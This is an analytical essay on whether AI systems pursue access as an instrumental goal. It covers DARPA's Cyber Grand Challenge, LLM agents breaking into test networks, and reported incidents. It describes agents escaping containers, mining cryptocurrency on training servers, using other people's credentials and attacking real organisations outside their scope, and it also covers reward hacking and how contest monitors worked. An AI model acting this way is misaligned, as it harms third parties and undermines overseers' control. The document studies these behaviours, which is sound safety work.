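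The contest called an attack a "proof of vulnerability". Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, the organisers' account of the scoring, list two kinds:

- A controlled crash, in which the service failed with two of the processor's registers holding values agreed with the organisers in advance. This stood in for an attack that runs the intruder's own code.
- A disclosure, in which the service revealed four consecutive bytes from a block of secret data. This stood in for the theft of a secret.

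### Scoring a round

In each round, a system's score for one service was

$$100\times A\times S\times E,\qquad E=1+\frac{k}{6}.$$

Availability, $A$, ran from 0 to 1 and measured how properly and efficiently the system's copy still worked. Security, $S$, was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in that copy and 1 if any did. Evaluation, $E$, depended on $k$, the number of rivals, out of six, against which the system's own proof succeeded.

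If a system's copy works perfectly, no rival breaks it, and the system's proof succeeds against two rivals, the system earns $100\times1\times2\times(1+2/6)$, or about 267 points. If a rival does break its copy in the same round, the system earns about 133. A system that does nothing earns 200 if no rival breaks its copy and 100 if one does.

Installing a patch took the service down for a round, so it scored 0 for that round. For a system with no proof of vulnerability of its own, patching a service that had not been compromised lost 200 points and saved 100 in each later round in which an attack would have succeeded. The patch raised the total score only if it stopped attacks in more than two rounds. Once an attack was under way, patching lost only 100 points and produced a net gain from the second protected round.

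### Results

DARPA (2016) awarded $2 million to ForAllSecure, $1 million to Xandra's team and $750,000 to Shellphish. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) compiles the scores and counts the successful attacks in the published data. That count, given below, includes repeated successes against the same service.

| System | Points | Successful proofs | Services it broke | Own services that rivals broke |
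|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 |

Skill at attacking did not determine the final ranking. Mechanical Phish broke the most services but came third, while Mayhem won even though a malfunction stopped its attacks about halfway through. Xandra broke only four services but kept scoring on them, which fits GrammaTech's statement that Xandra's main strength in attack was speed. *Xandra* (Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser, 2018) reports that the system ranked first in security, second in availability and fourth in evaluation.

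The seven systems together proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 challenge sets. Thompson and Vidas traced what each successful proof had used and found that in half of the 20, the attack was not the one the service's author had planned. Six involved flaws the author didn't know about, and four used the planted flaw in an unexpected way.

The systems also repaired software. Communications of the ACM reports that they produced 421 new pieces of security software in total, presumably mostly patched services. Galactica submitted patched services 108 times and Mechanical Phish 107 times, while Mayhem patched only 10 services. Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 challenge sets but had to withdraw 17, because 10 broke the service and 7 slowed it too much.

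Shellphish had expected rivals to break about 70% of the services, so it programmed Mechanical Phish to patch nearly everything. The resulting downtime lost the system about 17,000 points, more than the 15,590-point gap between it and first place. The team later recalculated the results under other strategies. Patching a service only after launching an attack on it would have earned 271,506 points and won the contest, while never patching would have earned 267,065.

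Team Shellphish also scored an imaginary system that connected to the contest and then did nothing. They assumed that once a proof had worked against any team, it would work against the idle system for as long as the service stayed in play. The idle system would have earned 255,678 points, enough for third place. This may overstate its score, since some teams may have held back attacks that would have failed against patched rivals but worked against an idle one. Team Shellphish think this unlikely to matter much, because Mayhem left most of its services unpatched and so remained a target for such attacks.

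The idle system does well because the rule awarded 200 points for every service that nobody broke, which was most of them. A high score is therefore poor evidence of a capable attacker, and the number of proofs is a better measure.

Mayhem then played against human teams at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference whose organisers had adopted the same format. It came last of 15 with 72,047 points, just behind a team with 73,368 and far behind the winner's 113,555. DARPA's programme manager had predicted this, saying any other finish would be shocking. Brumley notes that Mayhem was ahead of some teams on two of the three days.

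Mechanical Phish also took part, assisting Shellphish's human players. It used their interactions with each service as starting points for its own search and accounted for more than half of the flaws the combined team found.

### What a successful exploit left behind

The services ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. Ordinary Linux has more than 300 system calls, which are the requests a program can make to the operating system. DECREE had seven, which let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, reserve memory, release memory, or get random numbers. According to Team Shellphish, it also had no file system or other lasting storage.

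An exploit that took over a service could use only the seven calls available to that service. It had nowhere to store a tool for later, and none of the calls started another program or opened a connection to another computer. GrammaTech observes that the small set of calls would also have made the contest systems useless if they had escaped.

Neither kind of proof gave the attacker a reusable credential. The controlled crash stopped the service. The disclosure revealed secret data, but the data changed each time the service started, so the four stolen bytes did not help with the next attack. Mechanical Phish's 402 successes against 15 services were mostly the same break-ins repeated against different rivals and in different rounds.

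Some services did have their own logins. GrammaTech describes one that gave each user a random identifier, which the user had to send back before doing anything else. A recorded identifier didn't work in a new session, so Xandra looked for such values in its recordings and tried replacing them with newly issued ones. Without a valid identifier, its search would have stopped at the login. In the terms used for the planners, logging in gave Xandra required access, which lasted for one session.

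The organisers' design also left little room for pivoting. Each team's services ran on separate computers, and attacking one gave no connection to another. A possible exception was a challenge set made of several programs, where controlling one program might have helped in attacking another. A line of code left in by mistake stopped Mechanical Phish from exploiting these sets.

The scoring system was a much more valuable target. DARPA's *CGC* page describes a purpose-built, air-gapped network, with no connection to the outside. According to Thompson and Vidas, the only thing that crossed the gap during the final was a disc carried out by a robot. Inside the network, however, the systems had to exchange data with the organisers' computers to play. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that DARPA refused to give teams a runnable copy of this interface in advance, so that nobody could develop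 attacks on it.

The organisers also checked the submissions for attempts to subvert the contest's infrastructure, which the rules prohibited (Thompson and Vidas, 2018). They ran the submitted attacks, patches and filters in a simulated copy of the arena while a monitor tracked the operating system from outside. According to Intel's *Simics Software Automates Cyber Grand Challenge Validation*, the monitor checked for changes to user credentials, changes to the tables that control memory, and two signs that the core of the operating system was running code it shouldn't.

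The monitor detected no attempt at subversion. This is good evidence that no submission broke out of DECREE, since a successful breakout would probably have triggered at least one of the four checks. It is weaker evidence about the interface, because the monitor examined the submitted software and not the systems that sent it.

### Loops and back doors

Two practices come closer to lasting control, and in both cases the designers appear to have planned them before the contest.

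After scoring, one team's attacks put the rival service they had taken over into an endless loop. This used up processor time on the rival's computer and could slow its other services, reducing their availability and the points they earned. The team gained no points directly, but lowering a rival's score could improve its own place in the contest. Price and colleagues call this a "clever hack" and did not measure whether it changed any scores. They think it could have worked, since at least two teams badly slowed their own services with faulty patches.

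The loop required no further break-in because it reused control the attacker already had, for as long as the service kept running. The control was optional because the proof had already succeeded without it.

The other practice was to hide a back door in a patch. Every team could download its rivals' patched services, and a team short of good patches might install someone else's. Several teams therefore added a back door that only they could use, which let them break into the copy of any rival that installed the patch. Mechanical Phish put a back door in every patched service it submitted.

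Such a back door would have given persistent access for as long as the rival kept the borrowed patch. Price and colleagues report that nobody installed one during the final, so no team benefited directly. The back door may still have been useful as a deterrent, because some teams had told the organisers they were worried about rivals copying their work.

The back doors are instrumental, since their only purpose was to win points later or to stop rivals from winning them. But the designers did the instrumental reasoning. Mechanical Phish added its back door as a standard step in preparing a patch, much as CALDERA's later versions collected credentials because that action came next on a list.

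### No reward or no planner?

One explanation for why the systems did not accumulate access is that they had nothing to gain from it in the arena. The other is that they had no general planner, so they could not have considered keeping access even if it had been valuable.

The scoring rule and DECREE support the first explanation. In the earlier notation, a system should pursue access if $V_1-V_0>c$. For most kinds of lasting control over a rival's service, $V_1$ and $V_0$ were equal, because systems earned points for proofs but not for control, and control did not enable anything else. An ideal planner would therefore also not have pursued it.

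A team could launch up to ten attacks per round on each of a rival's services without penalty, so the cost $c$ was not what held the systems back. Some systems launched generic attacks whenever they had nothing better, including random guesses at the secret data, one of which succeeded.

The loops and back doors show that designers found a use for continued control where it could affect the result. Designers also followed the scoring rule closely in other ways. In the qualifying round, where any crash counted as a successful attack, at least one team's patches made the service exit whenever it was about to crash.

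Yet the first explanation can't account for the scoring system. Controlling it could have decided who won $2 million, so $V_1-V_0$ was very large. The organisers built an air gap and a monitor to guard against this, though they were mainly worried about the human competitors, whom they regarded as some of the best hackers in the world.

The second explanation matters more for the scoring system. Mechanical Phish had separate components for finding crashes, building exploits, making patches and scheduling the work. The component that chose what to submit could pick a patch, delay it or withdraw it. Nothing in the published design represents the organisers' computers as targets. Brumley similarly says that machines in general look only for the kinds of flaw they have been programmed to look for.

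Mechanical Phish could not plan very far even inside a single program. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues call its method a "bag of techniques". A human attacker will often use other functions of a program to set up the right conditions before triggering a flaw, but Mechanical Phish could not go back and add these steps. It depended on the fuzzer happening to find a crash that already included them. A system that can't plan two steps within one program is unlikely to plan a route through several computers.

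Its patching errors also support the second explanation, because they were errors in something the rule did reward. Mechanical Phish kept patching services although few were under attack, and its designers later found a better strategy in the data. This is not conclusive, since a system could not easily tell during the contest whether a rival had broken one of its services. But another team's system replaced working attacks with random guesses at least twice, and lost the points. Because these systems missed such obvious gains, we can learn little from their failure to take a subtle one.

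The lack of reward is enough to explain how the systems treated their rivals' services, and a better planner would probably have changed little beyond adding more loops. The lack of a planner is probably the main reason they never tried to attack the scoring system, though the air gap and DECREE would have made success difficult anyway. The contest is therefore no evidence that a capable system would show restraint. The human teams at DEF CON would be a useful comparison, since they played in the same format and could certainly plan. They would have thought of attacking the scoring system, so if they left it alone, it was because of the rules, the risk of getting caught or the difficulty.

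DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in 2025, let systems use language models and had them work on real open-source software with the source code available. The systems no longer attacked one another, and the scoring put more weight on repairing flaws than on proving them. Because a language model can at least consider looking for a credential or reading the scoring code, the lack of a planner is a weaker explanation for this later generation. The lack of reward is a stronger explanation, since there was no rival's service to hold on to.

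## Language-model agents told to break into test networks

A language-model agent can read whatever it finds on a machine, write its own commands and try steps that no designer listed. To find out how far this ability goes, researchers tell an agent to break into a test network. They assign it the goal of gaining access to a final target and measure whether it can work out which other access it needs to get there.

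### Where unaided models failed

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, built 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The goal is to copy key data files out of ten of the networks and to gain administrator privilege on key machines in the other thirty. Each network contains 2 to 48 of these files or machines, and an attack may take 5 to 104 tasks.

One network imitates the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax. The real intruders took over two web servers, found readable credentials on one of them, and used those to get into the databases. The web servers were useful mainly as a route to the databases, so this network is a reasonable test of instrumental planning.

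The researchers first tried four existing language-model systems on ten of the networks, giving most systems several attempts per network. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success if it acquired at least one critical asset. Only one system succeeded, a plain command line with a prompt that the researchers had written with an expert's help. With Sonnet 4, its best model, this system later succeeded in 3 of the full set of 40 networks.

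Singer and colleagues compared the system's logs with a reference solution for each network to see what had gone wrong. Between 47% and 90% of its actions were irrelevant to the solution, such as guessing passwords or attacking services with no exploitable flaw. Many of the relevant attempts failed because the commands were wrong. When the system took over a machine, it often repeated the exploit for every new command instead of setting up a stable connection, and repeating the exploit became less reliable with each further machine. The output of old commands also piled up in the model's input, which probably made it harder for the model to keep to a plan.

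The older program CALDERA did no better. It frequently attacked the computer it was running on.

### What a layer of high-level actions added

With Incalmo, the researchers' own system, the model chooses among five actions instead of writing commands. It can scan a network, move to another machine, raise its privileges, search a machine for information, or copy data out. Conventional programs then carry out the action. Other services store information gathered during the attack, use it to work out possible attack paths, and maintain control of the machines already taken.

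With Sonnet 4 choosing the actions, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, and in 28 of those it succeeded on all five attempts. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

Singer and colleagues then tested the system with and without some of its parts on ten networks, using ten different models. The complete system succeeded in six to nine networks, depending on the model. When they replaced the five high-level actions with 19 lower-level ones, it succeeded in none with any model, even though the model could still use the record and the attack paths. Removing the model's access to those two services while keeping the high-level actions had a smaller effect, reducing the number of successes by one to five networks.

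It is hard to tell from these results how much of the means-end reasoning the model did itself. The action for searching a machine looks for credentials in the usual places, and the program that moves to another machine queries the attack-path service. As with CALDERA, the designers had already decided that credentials were worth looking for.

The model still had to combine the actions sensibly. In one run on the Equifax-like network, Sonnet 4 took over a web server that turned out to offer no route to the databases. It then took over the other web server, searched it, and used the credentials it found there to take over the databases. Taking over the first server was still a reasonable attempt to find a route it needed.

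On the three networks where Incalmo failed, an attacker had to scan once from outside and again from inside. Singer and colleagues conclude that the system seemed not to understand that scans from different places can give different results. Getting a new view of the network is one of the main reasons to take over an intermediate machine, so a system that misses this difference will undervalue access even if its goal depends on it.

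### Adding a classical planner

In December 2025, Wang and colleagues tried to supply the missing structure with a planner like Core Security's. In their system, CheckMate, a classical planner keeps track of the attack and a language model carries it out.

The researchers first tested existing systems on 120 deliberately vulnerable applications. The best was Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, running Sonnet 4.5 with no special tools for attacks. It was good at correcting its own commands and abandoning stalled ones, but poor at sticking to a plan. It might look for an exploit in one place, switch to another, download something promising and then drop it for an unrelated idea. It also skipped investigative steps and went straight to an attack based on what the model remembered.

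The planner makes up for this in three ways. It keeps a list of established facts, so the system doesn't lose discoveries in pages of output. It uses preconditions and effects to work out which actions are possible or could become possible, so it doesn't overlook any. It also tracks what the system has already done, which reduces repetition. If the known facts are enough for the planner to find a plan that reaches the goal, CheckMate follows that plan. Otherwise, the language model picks the action it judges most promising from those the planner has identified.

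CheckMate obtained an ordinary user's command line on the target in 88% of its attempts. On 20 targets that both systems could break into, it took an average of 7.75 minutes and $0.68, less than half the time and less than half the money Claude Code needed. It was also more consistent than Claude Code, which failed to solve about a quarter of the tasks on all three of its attempts.

The comparison doesn't isolate the planner's contribution, since CheckMate also had ready-made actions for specialised tools that Claude Code rarely used. A larger limitation is that each target was a single vulnerable application, often with no other machine to reach and no useful credential to find. The experiment provides good evidence that explicit preconditions help a model carry out one break-in, but little evidence about long chains of access.

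*CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous capabilities, describes the same weakness. Models often did well on individual tasks but failed to put them in sequence or to recover from their own errors. The benchmark's scenarios use attack trees, which list each step's preconditions, to track how far a model gets. The weakness has been shrinking quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on these scenarios of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

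### Thirty-two steps without a planner

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an agent has to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as having 32 steps in nine stages, including stealing credentials and moving between machines. The agent has standard security tools and a method for condensing old output, but no separate planner.

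AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 completions in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. But the newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

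Completion rates over a long chain can exaggerate changes in skill. Suppose every step had the same chance $p$ of success and a single failure ended the attempt. The chance of finishing would be $p^{32}$, so

$$p^{32}=0.3\ \Rightarrow\ p\approx 0.963,\qquad p^{32}=0.6\ \Rightarrow\ p\approx 0.984.$$

Raising the success rate at each step by about two percentage points would double the completion rate. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can retry and some steps are much harder than others. It may explain why, within months, agents went from never finishing to finishing often.

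Models also got further when they were allowed more computing, which AISI measures in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. This held throughout the range tested, up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. On AISI's shorter, self-contained hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest with 2.5 million tokens per task, and always solved all six with no limit. An agent that fails to gain some piece of access may therefore only have run out of tokens.

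Singer and colleagues argued that their high-level actions mattered more than model size, which was true of the models they tested. These results make part of that argument out of date, because by spring 2026 the best models could complete a long attack by writing their own commands, although on a different network.

### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones contains a route that its designers planted, so an agent can assume that a route exists, and the designers know its steps. AISI's next major test, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), used a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

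Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts.

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

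According to Thesis9, AISI saw the two successful models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it had not observed in its earlier networks. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can work out for itself which access a goal requires, because nobody had given the models a list of useful actions or laid out a chain of machines for them to find.

A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, which made the test easier, though they still had no login credentials. The result is therefore stronger evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one from outside, and AISI plans to test the two separately. No security team was watching, so the runs don't show whether the models could have avoided detection.

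### Access beyond what the task needed

None of the measures in these studies counts access beyond what the attack needed. Singer and colleagues count critical assets, and AISI counts steps or completed attacks. Wang and colleagues record eleven milestones, one of which is obtaining credentials or private data of any kind, whether or not the attack needed them. On all these measures, an agent that took over twice as many machines as it needed could score the same as one that took over only the necessary ones.

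Singer and colleagues mention a few cases in passing. In one attempt, Incalmo with the small model Haiku 3.5 took over all 15 external web servers twice, which wasted 35 minutes. It gained nothing by retaking them, so it had probably lost track of what it had done. In other attempts the model stopped after acquiring a single critical asset, although it could have found more through the attack-path service. The researchers consider this a shortcoming, but they describe the agent's goal as trying to copy data out of a network, and by that description an agent with one asset had arguably finished.

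The unaided models' password guessing is weak evidence of accumulation. They were trying to gain credentials that the reference solution did not need, but they were mostly lost. When an agent tries everything it can because it doesn't know where the target is, its behavior shows little about what it would do with a clear route.

Singer and colleagues logged the stages of the attack graph that each attempt reached. Those logs contain most of the data needed to count the machines and credentials that an agent took after it already had a workable route to the target. This count would leave out exploration to find a route, such as taking the first web server in the Equifax-like run. Zero Energy would be harder to score because it has no planted route for comparison. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their office tasks by checking beforehand that the weaker tools were sufficient, and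 a test network with a known direct route would allow the same check.

Surplus access can matter even if the agent that gained it never uses it. In the experiments for RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used progress that another had already made against the same target, which saved time and money.

### Ability and inclination

All these agents attacked because someone told them to, and the tests removed most of the usual reasons to hold back. One prompt in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another collection of test networks, authorises all actions in the environment and instructs the agent to use as much of its 500-round budget as possible. The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms. For Zero Energy, AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

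These tests easily meet the earlier condition $V_1-V_0>c$, because the instruction makes success valuable, the network's layout makes intermediate access necessary, and the test conditions keep $c$ close to zero. Any sufficiently capable system that follows instructions should therefore pursue access. Its success shows that it can find and gain the access it needs, but doesn't by itself show that the same model would look for credentials if asked to tidy a spreadsheet.

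A poor result may not mean that a model lacks skill. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's reasoning models because a safeguard in the public service stopped the models from carrying out attacks, so scoring them at zero would have been misleading. Such a block also doesn't show that the model itself would hold back, since it may stop an agent that would otherwise have gone ahead.

The difference matters in practice for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese open-weight model performed about as well as Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new test networks, although neither completed the hardest. AISI notes that users can remove such a model's safeguards and that its developer can't recall it. Much then depends on what the user asks for and what the model is inclined to do.

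If a model can cross a hardened network unaided in tests, it can plan an attack, unlike the Cyber Grand Challenge systems, so a lack of that ability doesn't explain its restraint. If GPT-6.2 Astra leaves an easily usable credential alone, the reason more likely lies in its task, its training or the expected downsides of using it.

When agents are told to break into networks, limits on which systems they may attack can make the test more informative about their inclinations. In a test that AISI began on 25 July 2026, agents were told to break into three connected simulated environments, and were given a list of the networks in scope and the names of several systems that were out of scope. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had live internet access, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained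 action against real people and organisations. The order to attack the simulated environments explains why the agents were hacking, but it did not authorise them to act against anyone outside those environments.

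## Agents that took access nobody had assigned

An agent told to break into a network has to look for access, so we can learn more about instrumental subgoals from agents that took access their instructions didn't cover. Developers and testers have published several such cases since 2024.

Each case has four possible explanations. The agent may have been troubleshooting, as a technician would when a machine fails. It may have repeated a habit that its training rewarded. It may have misunderstood the scope of its task. Or it may have worked out that the access would help it reach its goal. More than one can be true of the same run, but they predict different behavior. An agent that was troubleshooting should return to the assigned task, and one that misunderstood its scope should stop when someone corrects it. A trained habit should depend on what the training rewarded. An agent that seeks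 access only as a means should stop seeking it when an easier route to its goal appears.

### The container that failed to start

In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1 models on more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the player must find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The *o1 system card* describes one attempt by o1-preview before its final safety training. The challenge was to exploit flawed software running in a container, an isolated environment on a larger host machine. The container never started because of a bug in the test equipment.

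The model searched the test network for the cause and found that a configuration error had left open the interface for managing containers on the host. It used this interface to identify the broken container and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, the model started a new copy of the container and got the flag from it, without attacking the flawed software.

OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from its models. It also said the episode showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. OpenAI doesn't explain how its staff noticed the run.

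As far as anyone knows, the model needed access to the host to reach its goal, since the intended route no longer existed. It could also have reported the fault and stopped. Troubleshooting explains the search and the attempted repair, but a successful repair would have restored the exercise. The model instead used its control of the host to skip the exercise, which looks much more like reasoning from goal to means.

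This run only partly fits the instrumental convergence thesis, which concerns means that serve many different goals. The run had one goal and one obstacle, and OpenAI reports no attempt to keep the access afterwards. It also required little skill. The tested versions of o1-preview solved fewer than 8% of the professional-level challenges, even with 12 attempts at each.

### Mining on the training servers

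*Let It Flow* (2025), a report from an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the training of ROME, a model for programming and other multi-step work. During reinforcement learning, ROME practised tasks in sandboxes where it could use tools and run code. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal network resources.

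The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs, and the unusual traffic consistently appeared when the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed it starting the steps that led to the traffic. In one instance, the agent set up a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The team also found that some of the processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. No task prompt had asked for the connection or the mining, and the tasks did not need them.

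*Let It Flow* explains the behaviours as "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase is hard to interpret, because something instrumental serves a goal and a side effect does not. Computing power, money and a connection to the outside are the sort of means that Omohundro's chess robot would seek, but the paper doesn't name a task that they would have advanced or quote any of the agent's reasoning from the episodes.

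Troubleshooting might explain why the agent probed the internal network, but it is unlikely to explain the mining. A misunderstanding of scope doesn't explain it either, because even an agent with permission to mine would need a reason to do it. Training may have reinforced mining if episodes that included it happened to score well, but the team doesn't report those scores. The agent may also have run outside software that mined without the agent planning it. Whatever the cause, the task didn't require the access. ROME is good evidence that an agent in training can take access nobody requested, though it provides only weak evidence about why.

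The report also doesn't show how common the behaviour was. The team analysed its logs statistically and sorted the problems into three broad categories, but published no counts for them. The team then built training tasks with hidden security pitfalls, paired with examples of safe behaviour.

### Other people's tokens

The case closest to ordinary office work involves Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Papirus reports in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor* that someone at Anthropic asked the model during internal testing to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched the system, found someone else's access token, and used it without asking. In another test, it had no tool for consulting an internal knowledge base, so it used a Slack token it found on the machine. The American Bazaar describes the same two cases, but both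 accounts are second-hand.

The GitHub token was optional if asking the user counts as a route to the goal, and asking should count, because a user who wants the change submitted can usually supply a login. Asking would have taken some time and the user might have refused, while the token worked at once and using it carried no obvious penalty.

This can reasonably be called troubleshooting, but it is also means-end reasoning, since the token supplied exactly what the task lacked. It seems less likely that the model misunderstood its scope when the credential was someone else's, although neither account quotes the model's reasoning. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview similarly searched for user credentials, and calls this reckless. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on that model, reports that the company was "fairly confident" that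 such acts were attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, with no hidden goal behind them.

### Claude on the open internet

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six test runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

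All six were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

| Model | Obstacle | Access taken | How the model treated its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It had difficulty reaching the simulated company | Credentials and a customer database at a real company with the same name | As real but part of the exercise, so it continued |
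| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan needed an account on a public software registry | The account, then a security company's credentials and database | As simulated, until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Systems and cloud accounts of unrelated organisations | As simulated, then as real, when it stopped |

A later search found a seventh run, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has examined that run only briefly.

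The flags were never on the real companies' systems, so breaking into those systems could not have helped the models find them. The access was instrumental only in the models' reasoning.

Mythos 5 shows this reasoning most clearly. It planned to publish malicious software on the registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. It needed an account to publish, an email address to open the account, and a phone number for the email services it tried. To pay for a phone number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider that worked. Anthropic mentions no further search for money, though a model with a general tendency to collect money would probably have kept looking.

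### Was it a misunderstanding?

In July Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the models' false belief that everything was simulated. The models had been told this, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

Anthropic later withdrew part of this account, conceding that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

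To test what Mythos 5 had understood, the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion at only 1% of its steps.

The researchers also added stronger evidence that the internet was real and restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had simply misunderstood, many more of the reruns should have stopped. A single line stating that the registry was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, although in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to publish.

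A misunderstanding of scope better explains Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because it was reachable and had the right name. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed, but it almost never checked the assumption for itself.

The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, which Anthropic first took as an encouraging sign. But it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns from that moment. Its behaviour changed far more when the researchers altered the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid justification. With this option, it abandoned the task within four steps in every rerun that began just after its original target disappeared. In reruns that began later, after it had deliberated about whether the internet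 was real, it abandoned the task within ten steps only 40% of the time.

The model had been looking for other machines because it was still trying to finish an exercise that had become impossible. Once it had a permitted way to stop, it no longer needed them. This is strong evidence that the access was a means to completing the task, and it fits poorly with any general preference for controlling more machines.

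An agent also seems less likely to stop once it is already carrying out an attack. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before a harmful step, it stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time, and without a reminder it never stopped. Reasoning from goal to means doesn't by itself explain why the reminder lost so much of its effect within three steps. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents.

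### What training had rewarded

Habits from training are harder to test, because the training data are enormous and mostly secret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the sets of tasks in use, for problems ranging from scoring that a model could cheat to tasks that didn't work. If a task is impossible to solve honestly, training can reward only the attempts that cheat. Anthropic thinks such flaws contributed to the incidents.

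Qi, Wright and colleagues tested this idea at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 real sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, some based on that summer's incidents, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never attacked anything without authorisation.

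This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to take access. The trained model behaved well when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaviour would not earn a high score, so the result does not show an automatic habit of collecting credentials. The training seems to have made the model pursue high scores more strongly and become more willing to do harm for them, and the model then chose means that suited the situation. A rewarded habit and reasoning from goal to means are therefore compatible explanations in this experiment.

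The experiment is weaker evidence of what caused the real incidents, because Qi and colleagues used only flawed tasks, while normal training includes many sound ones. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples of this reasoning appeared in training records but did not become more frequent as training went on.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants outside investigators to be able to settle such questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR proposes letting them run the models involved, read full transcripts and search the training data. They could also train models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR has since agreed to investigate the Claude incidents.

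### Striking cases and missing denominators

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The accompanying list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope. Twenty-five cases involve both. Overreach includes breaking out of sandboxes and using resources without permission, but the list also covers agents that faked results, so the total is not a count of unauthorised access.

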